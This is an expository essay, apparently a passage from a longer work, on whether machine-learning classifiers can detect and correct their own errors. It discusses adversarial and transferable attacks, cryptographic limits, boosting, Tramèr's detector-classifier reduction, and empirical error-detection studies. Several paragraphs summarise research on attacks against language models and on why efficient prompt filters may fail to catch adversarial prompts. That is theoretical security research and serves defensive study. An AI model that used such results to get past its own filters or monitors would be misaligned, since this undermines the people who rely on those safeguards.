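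Głuch and colleagues prove that every transferable attack on any task, even one built without encryption, yields a pair of distributions with a cryptographic property: they are easy to sample and statistically far apart, but no circuit within the defender's size bound can distinguish them. The theorem covers attackers no larger than the defenders they fool.

The attacker's distribution must differ from D because a defender has enough resources to learn a classifier with a low error rate on natural inputs, and that classifier errs much more often on the attack. Anyone who knew the true labels could detect the difference in a large enough batch, but by the definition of the attack, no small defender can.

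Such pairs matter because of their link to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random to every efficient observer. Many kinds of encryption rely on these generators, and Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that they exist exactly when such pairs do. Głuch and colleagues caution that their own pairs may not yield generators, because sampling from the pairs requires access to examples of the task. But the theorem shows that a transferable attack can exist only if the task involves a computationally hard problem.

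Sampled errors are also statistically far from natural inputs when the error rate is low, and anyone with labelled examples can collect them by rejection sampling. If even detectors with more computing power than this sampler cannot tell them from natural inputs, the two distributions are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. The claim that an efficient learner cannot detect its own sampled errors is therefore close to a cryptographic assumption about the task.

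### Tasks with many valid answers

Generative tasks, such as writing a summary or planning a journey, may have many correct answers. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither an attack nor a defence when the resource gap is slightly less than quadratic. Their result relies on assumptions about several cryptographic tools.

The task relies on a long computation that has to run step by step and can't be sped up substantially, even with many processors. An input at level ℓ contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that this state is correct. A valid answer contains a correct state at least √ℓ steps later, also with a proof. Half of the natural inputs are at level 1, a quarter at level 2, and so on, so only about one in a trillion is above level 40. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

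Suppose the defender can use a trillion steps for training. It runs the computation as far as it can, stores some of the states it reaches, and publishes a model that answers each input with a stored state that comes later in the computation than the input. This model answers almost all natural inputs correctly.

An attacker can start with a level 1 input and keep feeding the model its own answers. Each valid answer is itself an input at a higher level, and about two million rounds are enough to pass level one trillion. The model cannot supply states far beyond those its training reached, so it must eventually fail on some input. Half of the time, the attacker sends an encrypted version of that input, and otherwise it sends a natural readable input. The encryption hides the unusual level, so the batch looks natural, but the model gets about a quarter of it wrong.

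The defender might have hidden a stronger model that works only on encrypted inputs. To rule this out, the attacker encrypts inputs itself and tests the model on them. Gluch and colleagues use a form of encryption with many separate keys and attach some of the keys to natural inputs, so the attacker can decrypt and check the model's answers to these tests.

A defender that can compute after the input arrives does much better. It takes the state in the input and continues the computation for √ℓ steps, under the encryption if necessary. Attackers with a budget of about a trillion steps cannot reach levels far above a trillion, so about a million steps are enough for any input they can send. Gluch and colleagues call this an active adversarial defence. No published model of the permitted size can match it, even with the same training budget and against much weaker attackers.

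The result depends on limiting the published model to far fewer than √S steps per answer, where √S is a million in this example. A model allowed a million steps could continue the computation from the input, so the defender could publish the active defence. The theorem therefore shows that stored results cannot always replace fresh computation on the input.

A second task gives a similar result for data. Each level now stands for one more digital signature that a party can obtain only from examples, and a valid answer proves knowledge of more signatures than the input does. A defender that trains on K examples and draws 4√K new ones when the input arrives (4,000 if K is one million) can withstand attackers with up to K/4 examples. A model fixed after training on about K examples cannot withstand even attackers with somewhat more than √K examples.

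The computation task has no transferable attack, because the active defender's second phase can answer any attack within the budget without using the published model. It also has no adversarial defence, because every model the defender could publish fails. The argument does not carry over to classification, where a defender could put the extra computation into its flagging rule and flag every input on which the result differs from f's label. Only one label is correct, so a difference means that one of the two is wrong, whereas in a generative task both answers may be valid.

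Experiments on extra computation after the input arrives have given mixed results. Gluch and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who found that letting language models reason for longer made them more robust to many kinds of attack, but not when the attacker could cut the reasoning short or divert it. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning can make models less robust if the attacker sees it. In image recognition, Croce and colleagues (2022) tested several defences that adapt to each input and found that none outperformed fixed models once the attacker accounted for the adaptation. The theorem proves that extra computation can help on one task, but it does not explain these experiments, because its active defence runs a separate computation and does not use the trained model. It is not known whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse its trained model.

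Gluch and colleagues leave two more questions open. The first is whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence once the stronger side has a quadratic advantage, or at least some polynomial one. The second is whether a classification task can have neither when the advantage is less than quadratic. Their proofs do not transfer between the two settings, because the positive result for classification relies on a single correct label and the counterexample for generation relies on several valid answers.

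### From constructed tasks to natural ones

In every task with a known transferable attack, the correct answer depends on a message that the defender cannot read. Some real tasks resemble this. Suppose many emails carry encrypted attachments that the recipient can open but the spam filter cannot. If nearly all of these attachments are harmless, the filter will learn to let them through. An attacker can then encrypt a malicious file for the same recipient and send it in an email that the filter cannot distinguish from the others. Blocking all encrypted attachments would stop the attack, but it would also block the harmless ones. A better remedy is to scan the file after the recipient decrypts it, which in effect gives the defender the key.

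Recognising objects in photographs is less like this, because people decide what a picture shows by looking at it, without a secret key. A transferable attack would need natural-looking pictures that people label correctly but every classifier below a certain size gets wrong. No theorem rules this out. Every learnable classification task, including natural ones, has either an attack or a defence, but the proof does not show which one a given task has. Gluch and colleagues construct a defence for cut-offs on a line that works against attackers of any size, so some simple tasks do have a defence. Experiments in which an attack on one trained model also fools others do not settle the question for photographs, because a transferable attack must also fool defenders that nobody has built yet.

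The same gap between constructed and natural cases arises with language models. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient prompt filter with much less computing power than the model can tell adversarial prompts from benign ones. They acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in a contrived way, but note that in cryptography, weaknesses that first seemed artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program running on the Ethereum blockchain.

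The Ethereum theft is a good reason not to dismiss a weakness because it looks artificial. But the program contained the flaw that the thieves exploited, whereas nobody has shown that ordinary training produces models like those that Ball and colleagues construct. Their theorem shows that no method of building fast filters is guaranteed to work for every language model, but it leaves open whether a fast filter can protect a particular one.

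## Whether detecting errors means being able to correct them

Głuch and Urbanke's intuition is that a learner able to recognise its errors would already have removed them. This holds if the detector flags every error and nothing else. Most detectors miss some errors and flag some correct answers, and whether the learner can use such a detector to correct f depends on how rare the errors are.

### When reversing flagged answers helps

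Let t be the true-flag rate, the share of f's errors that the detector flags, and u the false-flag rate, the share of correctly labelled natural inputs that it flags. Reversing f's answer on every flagged input removes errors on a share ηt of natural inputs and creates new ones on a share (1 − η)u. The error rate becomes

η − ηt + (1 − η)u,

which is lower than η only if

t/u > (1 − η)/η.

This is the same as requiring that more than half of the flagged natural inputs be errors. At an error rate of 1%, the detector has to flag errors at more than 99 times the rate at which it flags correct answers. At 0.1%, the ratio has to exceed 999.

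Suppose f labels 100,000 natural inputs and gets 1,000 of them wrong. It gives 10,000 answers with low confidence, including 910 of the errors. A rule that flags every low-confidence answer catches 91% of sampled errors and flags 10% of natural inputs. A batch of ten sampled errors is then easy to distinguish from a batch of ten natural inputs. If the defender raises an alarm when the rule flags at least six of the ten, it misses about one batch of sampled errors in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on about one natural batch in 6,800.

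But the low-confidence group also contains 9,090 correct answers, so u is about 9.2% and t/u is about 10, far short of 99. If the learner reverses every answer in the group, it corrects 910 errors and creates 9,090. The 90 errors outside the group bring the total to 9,180, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 9.2%.

Computer security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, most of its alarms will be real only if it raises fewer than about one false alarm per 50,000 harmless records. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that the person in charge would soon ignore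 them all.

Recognising a batch depends on how often the rule flags errors compared with natural inputs, which hardly changes as errors become rarer, but correcting f becomes proportionally harder. If f had an error rate of 10% and the rule had the same t and u, reversing the flagged answers would lower the error rate slightly, to 9.2%. So as the classifier becomes more accurate, a wider range of detectors can recognise its errors without being able to correct them.

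### Errors that a learner can locate but not correct

The classifier in this example can be perfectly calibrated, with scores that match its 90.9% accuracy on the low-confidence group. The scores then show where errors are more likely, but on every input its current answer is still more likely to be correct than the alternative. If identical emails are welcome to some recipients and spam to others, no classifier given only the email can do better.

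Głuch and Urbanke exclude this kind of randomness by assuming the realizable setting, but the learner can still lack the data to find the true labelling. Take the earlier task with one common input and ten rare ones, each with probability 0.0004. Suppose a learner has seen none of the rare inputs and guesses five of their labels wrong. It can infer that all its errors are among those ten inputs. By flagging all ten, it catches every sampled error and flags only 0.4% of natural inputs. Two natural inputs are both rare about once in 62,500 times, so a batch of two is enough to detect the attack. But reversing all ten guesses corrects five labels and makes the other five wrong, so the error rate stays the same. Here t/u and (1 − η)/η are both 499.

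This example shows that, in the setting Głuch and Urbanke assume, a learner can detect errors without being able to correct them. The learner can recognise sampled errors almost perfectly, but it has not removed them because it has no information about which of its guesses are wrong.

A learner can still use such a detector if someone else supplies the labels. In the first example, sending the 10,000 low-confidence inputs to human reviewers would lower the error rate from 1% to 0.09% if the reviewers made no mistakes. The classifier f would already have been right on about ten of every eleven inputs they checked.

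An attack can also supply labels, because it changes the base rate of errors. A defender that recognises that a batch consists entirely of sampled errors can reverse every answer f gives on it, including those the rule did not flag. If the batch also contains natural inputs, reversing the flagged answers helps once errors make up more than about 9.2% of the batch. With 20% sampled errors, for instance, it lowers the error rate from 20.8% to about 9.1%. With 5%, it would do more harm than good, even though a defender can detect that mixture in a large enough batch. The learner could not have made either correction before the attack, because the new information comes from the attacker.

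### Boosting by filtering

A learner can also change the base rate by training on a sample in which errors and correct answers are equally common, so that f is right exactly half the time. Reversing the flagged answers gives a hypothesis that is right on a share (t + 1 − u)/2 of this sample, or 90.9% in the low-confidence example. This share exceeds one half whenever the detector flags errors more often than correct answers. Głuch and Urbanke could therefore reply that boosting turns slight advantages over chance into high accuracy.

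Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, gave the first proof that this is possible. A weak learner is an algorithm that can find a hypothesis slightly better than guessing, and Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether every class with an efficient weak learner also has one that reaches any desired accuracy. Schapire's method, boosting by filtering, runs the weak learner on three differently filtered streams of labelled natural inputs:

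1. The first hypothesis, h₁, comes from unfiltered natural inputs.
2. For each input in the second sample, the method tosses a coin. On heads it draws natural inputs until h₁ gets one right, and on tails until h₁ gets one wrong. The weak learner finds h₂ from this sample, where h₁ is no better than chance.
3. The third sample contains only inputs on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and gives h₃.

The combined classifier takes a majority vote of three hypotheses. If each has an error rate of at most a on the distribution it was trained on, the vote has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³ on natural inputs. This bound equals the error rate of a vote among three hypotheses that each err independently with probability a. If a is 40%, one vote lowers the bound to 35.2%. Schapire then applies the same method to the combined classifiers, and after six levels, with 729 hypotheses, the bound is about 0.24%.

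Step 2 uses rejection sampling again, and half of the second sample follows the error distribution of h₁. An error-sampling adversary could supply that half immediately. A learner working alone must draw up to 4/ε natural inputs, on average, for each one it keeps, which is 4,000 when the target error rate ε is 0.001. Schapire reduced this to about 220 by deliberately adding errors to h₁ during training, so that the learner finds mistakes and disagreements sooner.

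One detector is not enough. Suppose h₁ is the classifier f from the low-confidence example, and h₂ is f with its low-confidence answers reversed. On the balanced sample, h₂ has an error rate of 9.1%, which is far better than a weak learner has to achieve. But h₁ and h₂ disagree on every low-confidence input and nowhere else, so h₃ decides the majority vote on the whole group. If h₃ is f again, the vote reproduces f. To improve on f, h₃ has to beat f's 90.9% accuracy on the group, and the detector cannot help with this because it flags every input in the group. Schapire's bound still holds, but for a = 9.1% it guarantees only an error rate of at most 2.3%, and f already achieves 1%.

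The theorem requires a weak learner that beats chance on every distribution over the inputs, so a single detector that beats chance on one distribution is not enough. Each round of boosting moves to a distribution on which the previous hypotheses have lost their advantage, and the weak learner has to find a new hypothesis that beats chance there. In the example, it would have to separate errors from correct answers within the low-confidence group, then do so again wherever the new rule failed.

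This requirement is necessary. Schapire cites a result by Kearns and Valiant about monotone Boolean functions, whose output never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. If all inputs are equally likely, an efficient learner can do slightly better than guessing on these functions, but no efficient learner can reach high accuracy. So on a single distribution, a slight advantage over guessing may be the best a learner can achieve.

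Later boosting methods need fewer hypotheses but still need new ones. In *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, Freund (1990) combined the smallest possible number of hypotheses and extended the method to learners whose accuracy varies with the distribution. Each round of Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm also requires a hypothesis that fits a new set of counterexamples.

The reply therefore works for a learner that can keep finding new detectors, because it would already have used them to improve its classifier. The reply fails for a learner whose only useful signal is its own confidence. Multicalibration describes that situation for small tests, and the hard-core lemma shows that for some tasks there is a single set of inputs on which every small circuit does barely better than chance.

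### Boosting a digit reader

Drucker, Schapire and Simard's *Improving Performance in Neural Networks Using a Boosting Algorithm* reports the first practical test of boosting by filtering, and shows how much new labelled data each round can require. They trained a network to read digits from US ZIP codes, and it misread 4.9% of 2,007 images held back from training. The gap between the network's two highest outputs roughly indicated where it was likely to be wrong. Rejecting the 11.5% of images with the smallest gap lowered the error rate on the rest to 1%. These figures imply that the network had read about 65% of the rejected images correctly.

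To correct errors as well as reject them, Drucker and colleagues needed thousands of misread images, but the network misread fewer than 1% of the 9,709 images it had trained on. They made more by slightly shifting, rotating, stretching or thickening the old ones. A deformed seven is still a seven, so each new image kept its original's label. They had to pass 153,000 deformed images through the first network to collect 9,709 for training the second, about half of which the first had misread. Collecting another 9,709 on which the two networks disagreed took 195,000 more deformed images.

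The third network, trained only on these disputed images, misread 16.9% of the held-back images on its own. Yet the three networks together misread only 4.0% when they voted, and 3.6% when their outputs were added instead. The comparison slightly favors the combined networks, because Drucker and colleagues also used the 2,007 held-back images to decide when to stop training. On a larger collection of digits with a separate test set, adding the outputs of two networks reduced the error rate from 1.4% to 0.8%.

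So the first network's errors contained structure that further training could use. The learner's improvement came from new networks trained on hundreds of correctly labelled examples of each kind of mistake. The confidence rule that rejected doubtful images would not have produced that improvement.

### A detector for small perturbations gives a classifier

When an attacker starts from a natural input and changes it slightly, detection implies a form of correction. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) considers classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust on a natural input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn a classifier that is robust in this sense into one that never rejects and correctly labels every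 input within ε/2 of x.

The new classifier receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label for it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find another input x′ first. Since x′ and x are both within ε/2 of x̂, x′ is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector either rejects an input within ε of x or gives it the correct label of x. It accepted x′, so its label for x′ is correct for x.

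Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. A receiver can detect up to four altered digits, because it takes five to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct up to two by choosing the nearer valid message. The receiver can therefore detect twice as many errors as it can correct, which is the same factor of two as in the theorem.

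The conversion also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. The proof uses a point halfway between the original input and the altered one, which exists for the usual measures of distance between images. The detector can be less accurate than the classifier on natural inputs, because it also rejects those within ε/2 of a change of label.

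Neither construction is practical for a neural network, since searching all the inputs around x̂ is an intractable optimisation problem, but the search needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that researchers should therefore be as surprised by a detector robust at ε as by a classifier robust at ε/2, unless extra computation when classifying an input can improve robustness. He does not know whether it can. The evidence he cites suggests that data is the scarcer resource. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, networks trained on perturbed images resist every tested attack on their training images but fail on new ones.

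### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the robustness claimed for 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up the reported rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors to get a lower bound on the claimed robustness at ε, then compared that bound with the robustness of the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

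A CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9 in straight-line distance. This implies that a classifier can have 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. A 2021 detector for handwritten digits had a claimed accuracy of at least 74% against changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the image with one of a different digit.

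Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested their detectors against a few fixed attacks rather than against attackers who knew about the detector. The comparison does not prove any particular claim false, but stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reports that researchers still evaluated detectors mostly against attackers with no information about them.

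Certified defences provide a fairer comparison because they come with a proof of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier that Tramèr examined reached 39% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The two figures are about as close as the theorem predicts.

The factor of two depends on not counting the rejection of an altered input as an error. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that this rewards detectors for rejecting inputs they could have labelled. One detector for handwritten digits rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and scored 75.5% on the usual measure against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. In a self-driving car,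 rejecting a slightly altered traffic sign might require a person to take over.

Chen and colleagues therefore count rejection as an error when the input has been changed by less than some share s of ε. For two labels, they show how to make an ordinary classifier reject inputs near its boundary. With the best choice of how much to reject, the new classifier's robust error at ε is at most the original's at (1 + s)ε/2. When s is 0, this is Tramèr's factor of two. When s is 1, every rejection within the attacker's reach counts as an error, and the bound is the original classifier's error at ε, so the guarantee shows no benefit from rejecting.

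### Why the reduction does not reach sampled errors

The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and Tramèr points out that this excludes some realistic attacks. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that the attacker can change completely, like a sticker on a road sign. One patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are each small, but no single small patch covers both. Two allowed changes can therefore combine into one that the attacker isn't allowed to make, and the detector's guarantee then doesn't cover the input that the search finds.

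Removing the limit on distance does not help. If ε is large enough for an attacker to turn any email into any other, robustness on a spam email requires the detector to label every email as spam or reject it. No detector can meet this condition for natural emails of both kinds while also labelling them correctly, so the theorem does not apply to any detector in this setting.

Sampled errors also have no original input to recover. When an attacker alters a photograph of a cat, the search is for an unaltered photograph nearby that the detector labels correctly. A sampled error, such as an email that f mislabels, is itself a natural input. It may have no close neighbour that f labels correctly, and if it has one, the neighbour's true label may be different.

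Tramèr also counts every rejection of a natural input as an error, even if the classifier got that input wrong. The low-confidence rule would then have an error rate of 10.09%, because it rejects 10% of natural inputs and misclassifies another 0.09%, compared with 1% for f alone. By this standard the rule is a poor detector, and the classifier that the theorem builds from it may be just as poor. A defender who uses the rule only to judge batches of ten avoids most of this added error, because they act on only about one natural batch in 6,800 and otherwise use f's answers as before.

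## Whether the errors of trained classifiers have learnable structure

The rule that flags low-confidence answers, which caught 91% of sampled errors and 10% of natural inputs, was an invented example, but researchers have tested many such rules on real classifiers. They usually test on inputs from the same source as the training data. The errors in such a test set are random draws from the error distribution, so these tests measure how well a rule detects the inputs that an error-sampling adversary would send.

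### Confidence as an error detector

Most neural classifiers end with a softmax function, which converts the raw scores for the classes (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) flagged inputs whose largest probability, or confidence, was low. They scored the detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random error. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The invented rule scores 0.909 if ties count as half.

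In these experiments, the detector's AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph. It was 0.82 for a simple classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The probabilities were misleading at face value, because the average confidence in wrong answers was 80% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on the digits. The detector works because confidence in correct answers is usually even higher.

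A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 still produces many false alarms on single inputs. Suppose the scores of errors and of correct answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5% of correct answers then catches 57% of errors. If the classifier errs on 1% of natural inputs, only about one in ten flagged inputs is an error.

An AUROC of 0.9 is enough to detect a batch of sampled errors, whatever the shape of the ROC curve. If the share of errors flagged never exceeded the share of correct answers flagged by more than J, the AUROC could be at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.9 guarantees a threshold where the gap is at least 55 percentage points. At an error rate of 1%, a defender who counts flags in a batch of 50 can then tell sampled errors from natural inputs, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in either direction. For the film-review classifier, which has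 an error rate of 11.9%, fewer than 120 reviews are enough. The defender can measure the normal flag rate on unlabelled natural inputs, but choosing the best threshold takes some labelled errors. An alarm doesn't prove an attack, because a run of blurred photographs might also lower confidence.

The film reviews have only two labels, so reversing a wrong answer corrects it. Reversing every answer this detector flags would help only if more than half of them were errors. Averaged over all levels of sensitivity, about 36% were.

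*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared the softmax confidence baseline with about a dozen alternatives, several of them designed to replace it. None beat it across a realistic range of failures. On test images from the same source as the training data, softmax confidence's AUROC ranged from 0.80 for one network on wildlife photographs to 0.96 for another on tissue samples. On CIFAR-10, the errors of a more accurate classifier were no harder to recognise. The AUROC was 0.937 for a convolutional network with an error rate of 5.6% and 0.949 for a vision transformer with an error rate of 1.2%.

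The transformer's AUROC was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit arithmetic but 0.693 with 16-bit arithmetic, which rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1. This rounding removed tiny differences between confidences near 100%, which contained much of the useful signal.

Jaeger and colleagues also object to AUROC as a measure of safety, because a change that adds easily spotted errors raises a classifier's AUROC while making the classifier worse. They prefer to average the error rate on accepted inputs over all thresholds, which accounts for the number of errors. Their measure is better for someone deploying a classifier. AUROC is more relevant to whether sampled errors look ordinary, since an error-sampling adversary sends only errors, however rarely the classifier makes them.

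### Comparing answers under small changes to the image

A detector can also check whether the classifier gives consistent answers. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, run the classifier on a photograph and its mirror image, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. They treat a large divergence as a sign of error. The method works even on classifiers that were trained on mirrored images too. They suggest that such training teaches a network to label each version correctly, without forcing it to give both versions the same probabilities.

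They scored natural errors and deliberate attacks separately, and the results differed greatly. In one comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an answer counted as wrong only if the true class was missing from the classifier's five best guesses. The detector's AUROC was 0.823 for natural errors, slightly above the 0.806 for softmax confidence, and 0.966 for images that an attacker had altered without knowing about the detector.

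In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found a sharper contrast between detecting natural errors and detecting attacked images. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score rises with the share of changes that leave the predicted label unchanged and falls as the confidence shifts. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, softmax confidence detected natural errors with an AUROC of 0.920, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.016 lower. For separating attacked images from clean ones, the consistency score reached 0.83 and confidence 0.37. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones, whereas natural errors tend to have lower confidence. A detector's performance on attacked images is therefore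 poor evidence of how well it would detect sampled errors.

Kalita and Singh also explain why consistency adds so little on natural errors. The margin is the difference between the two highest logits. To flip the label, a change to the image must close this gap, which means moving the logits a distance of at least the margin divided by √2. Confidence already reflects the margin, so consistency can help only if, at the same margin, the logits of wrongly labelled images move further than those of correctly labelled ones. Kalita and Singh measured this directly and got an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

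This resembles what we would expect from multicalibration, which is that small tests struggle to separate errors from correct answers given with equal confidence. But the result is about one kind of test, and other tests do better.

### Detectors that learn from labelled errors

Bahat and colleagues built a second detector for natural errors alone. It collects the highest logits for an image and five altered versions of it, and a small network learns from labelled examples which patterns in these logits accompany mistakes. On ImageNet, counting only the classifier's top answer, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.842 for softmax confidence.

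*ViLU* (2025) reports a larger gain with a detector for CLIP's errors. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the class name that fits best. The detector combines CLIP's representation of the image with its representations of the chosen class and the alternatives, so it can learn, for instance, that CLIP tends to mistake container ships for ocean liners. Its AUROC was 0.895 on ImageNet and 0.983 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.808 and 0.899 for a standard confidence score.

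These gains show that natural errors have structure that confidence does not capture. But both detectors learned from labels that the classifier had never used. Bahat and colleagues trained theirs on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images, because the classifier had already adapted to its own training set. CLIP had not been trained on the task, and someone with labelled ImageNet photographs could use them to train a better classifier directly. When *ViLU* was trained on captioned web images and then applied unchanged to twelve other data sets, it hardly beat confidence, with an average false-positive rate of 68.6% against 70.5% at the same sensitivity. So most of its advantage came from task-specific labels. Głuch and Urbanke's intuition is about a learner that has already learned what it can from its data, so a detector with extra data does not contradict it.

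Researchers have found much less to add to softmax confidence when they have no new labels to train on. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, take the features that a network computes just before its final layer and discard the directions in which they vary most, which largely duplicate what confidence measures. In the remaining directions, they measure how far an image lies from the training images of its predicted class, and combine this distance with softmax confidence. The only thing they tune for each network is the weight between the two signals, using labelled validation images.

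Shin and Kim tested their method against 19 others on ImageNet networks. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for a vision transformer, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for an older network with less reliable confidence. These averages cover corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult images, which D would not produce in those proportions. On ordinary validation images, the transformer's confidence alone scored 0.878, and Shin and Kim found that their method helps least where confidence already works well. The method also can't detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect it measures. An error-sampling adversary's batch would contain natural errors of that kind in their usual proportion.

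None of this undermines detection in batches, for which confidence alone is enough, but it matters more for correction. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a learner can use a test that finds structure beyond confidence to lower its squared loss, but it does so by adjusting its scores. If a filter is 95% confident about a group of emails and a detector shows that the filter is right about only 80% of them, the learner should lower its confidence to 80% and keep every label.

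Some researchers now look for signs of error inside the model. *FailSAE* (2026) predicts the mistakes of a model that handles both images and text, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into features that are easier to interpret. It sorts inputs into correct answers, natural errors, errors on unfamiliar kinds of image, and errors caused by attacks. Only the natural errors are relevant to error sampling, and a single score for all failures would not show how well the method detects natural errors.

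### Groups of related errors

Natural errors also cluster by subject. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of an image classifier with about 92% accuracy, the classifier labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. The next most common confusion, cats labelled as birds, occurred 28 times. Searching for groups on which a classifier does unusually badly is called slice discovery. A slice may be a pair of classes, as here, or a group that the labels do not record, such as photographs taken at night.

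A slice can be an excellent detector of errors and still not help correct them. The numbers of cats labelled as dogs and dogs labelled as cats are nearly equal, so the network confuses the two classes but shows no clear lean towards either. Knowing this does not identify which of the images it labels as cats are actually dogs.

Reversing a classifier's answers on a slice of inputs helps only if most of those answers are wrong, so whether a slice permits correction depends on its size. The spam filter has a 1% error rate, and three quarters of its mistakes are legitimate newsletters. If the newsletters it labels as spam make up 1% of all email, accepting them all would halve its error rate to 0.5%. If they make up 10%, accepting them all would raise the error rate to 9.5%. In both cases, newsletters would be heavily overrepresented in a batch of sampled errors.

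Slice discovery normally starts from labelled examples that the classifier got wrong. A defender who finds a small slice that the classifier mostly gets wrong has learned something new, but has learned it from the labels. Once the defender corrects the classifier on that slice, few of its errors fall there, so an adversary that samples the new classifier's errors will mostly send examples from elsewhere. Repeated corrections should leave mainly slices on which the classifier is right more often than wrong.

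### Training on errors with their wrong labels

A deployed classifier receives a batch of its sampled errors without labels and gives each input a wrong one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, tested what a new network can learn from inputs with such wrong labels. He trained a network for only two passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, after which it classified 62.5% of those images and 63.1% of test images correctly. He then relabelled all the training images with the network's answers and discarded every image it had labelled correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels.

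A new network with random starting weights was trained only on images the first network had misclassified, with the first network's wrong answers as the labels. It labelled 49.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The wrong labels still reflected patterns the first network had learned, and those patterns give the correct label most of the time. Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

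In a further experiment he used images unrelated to the task. A network that classified handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. The pictures contained no digits, so the new network must have learned about digits from the first network's labels.

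The main experiment comes very close to the error distribution, because it uses natural photographs in the same proportions as the network's own mistakes. The photographs come from the network's training set, but its accuracy there was almost the same as on new images, so it had hardly begun to memorise them. The main limitation is that the first network was poor, with a 37% error rate, so many of its mistakes were on easy images. A learner might learn less from the errors of an accurate classifier.

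The result does not mean that a learner can improve itself by training on sampled errors with its own labels. The new network did worse than the one it imitated, and its training labels described that first classifier, which the learner already has. The problem is clearer with two labels, where f always gives the opposite of the true label on the error set. The data then fit f and the exact reverse of the true labelling equally well, and give no evidence for the true labelling. By contrast, the later networks in the boosted digit reader of Drucker and colleagues trained on mistakes with correct labels, and the combined system improved.

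### Perturbed images that teach and perturbed images that do not

Wallace was responding to a better-known experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which used images altered to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes and repeats the experiment. The experimenter changes each training image slightly so that the classifier's answer moves from the true class to the next one on the list, then labels the image with that next class. For example, a photograph of a cat is altered so that the classifier calls it a deer, and the experimenter labels it "deer". To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled, yet a new classifier trained on it gets many unaltered test images right (43.7% in the original experiment on CIFAR-10).

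Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the changes contain "features", patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. If the changes had merely exploited accidents in one network ("bugs"), another network could not have learned anything useful from them.

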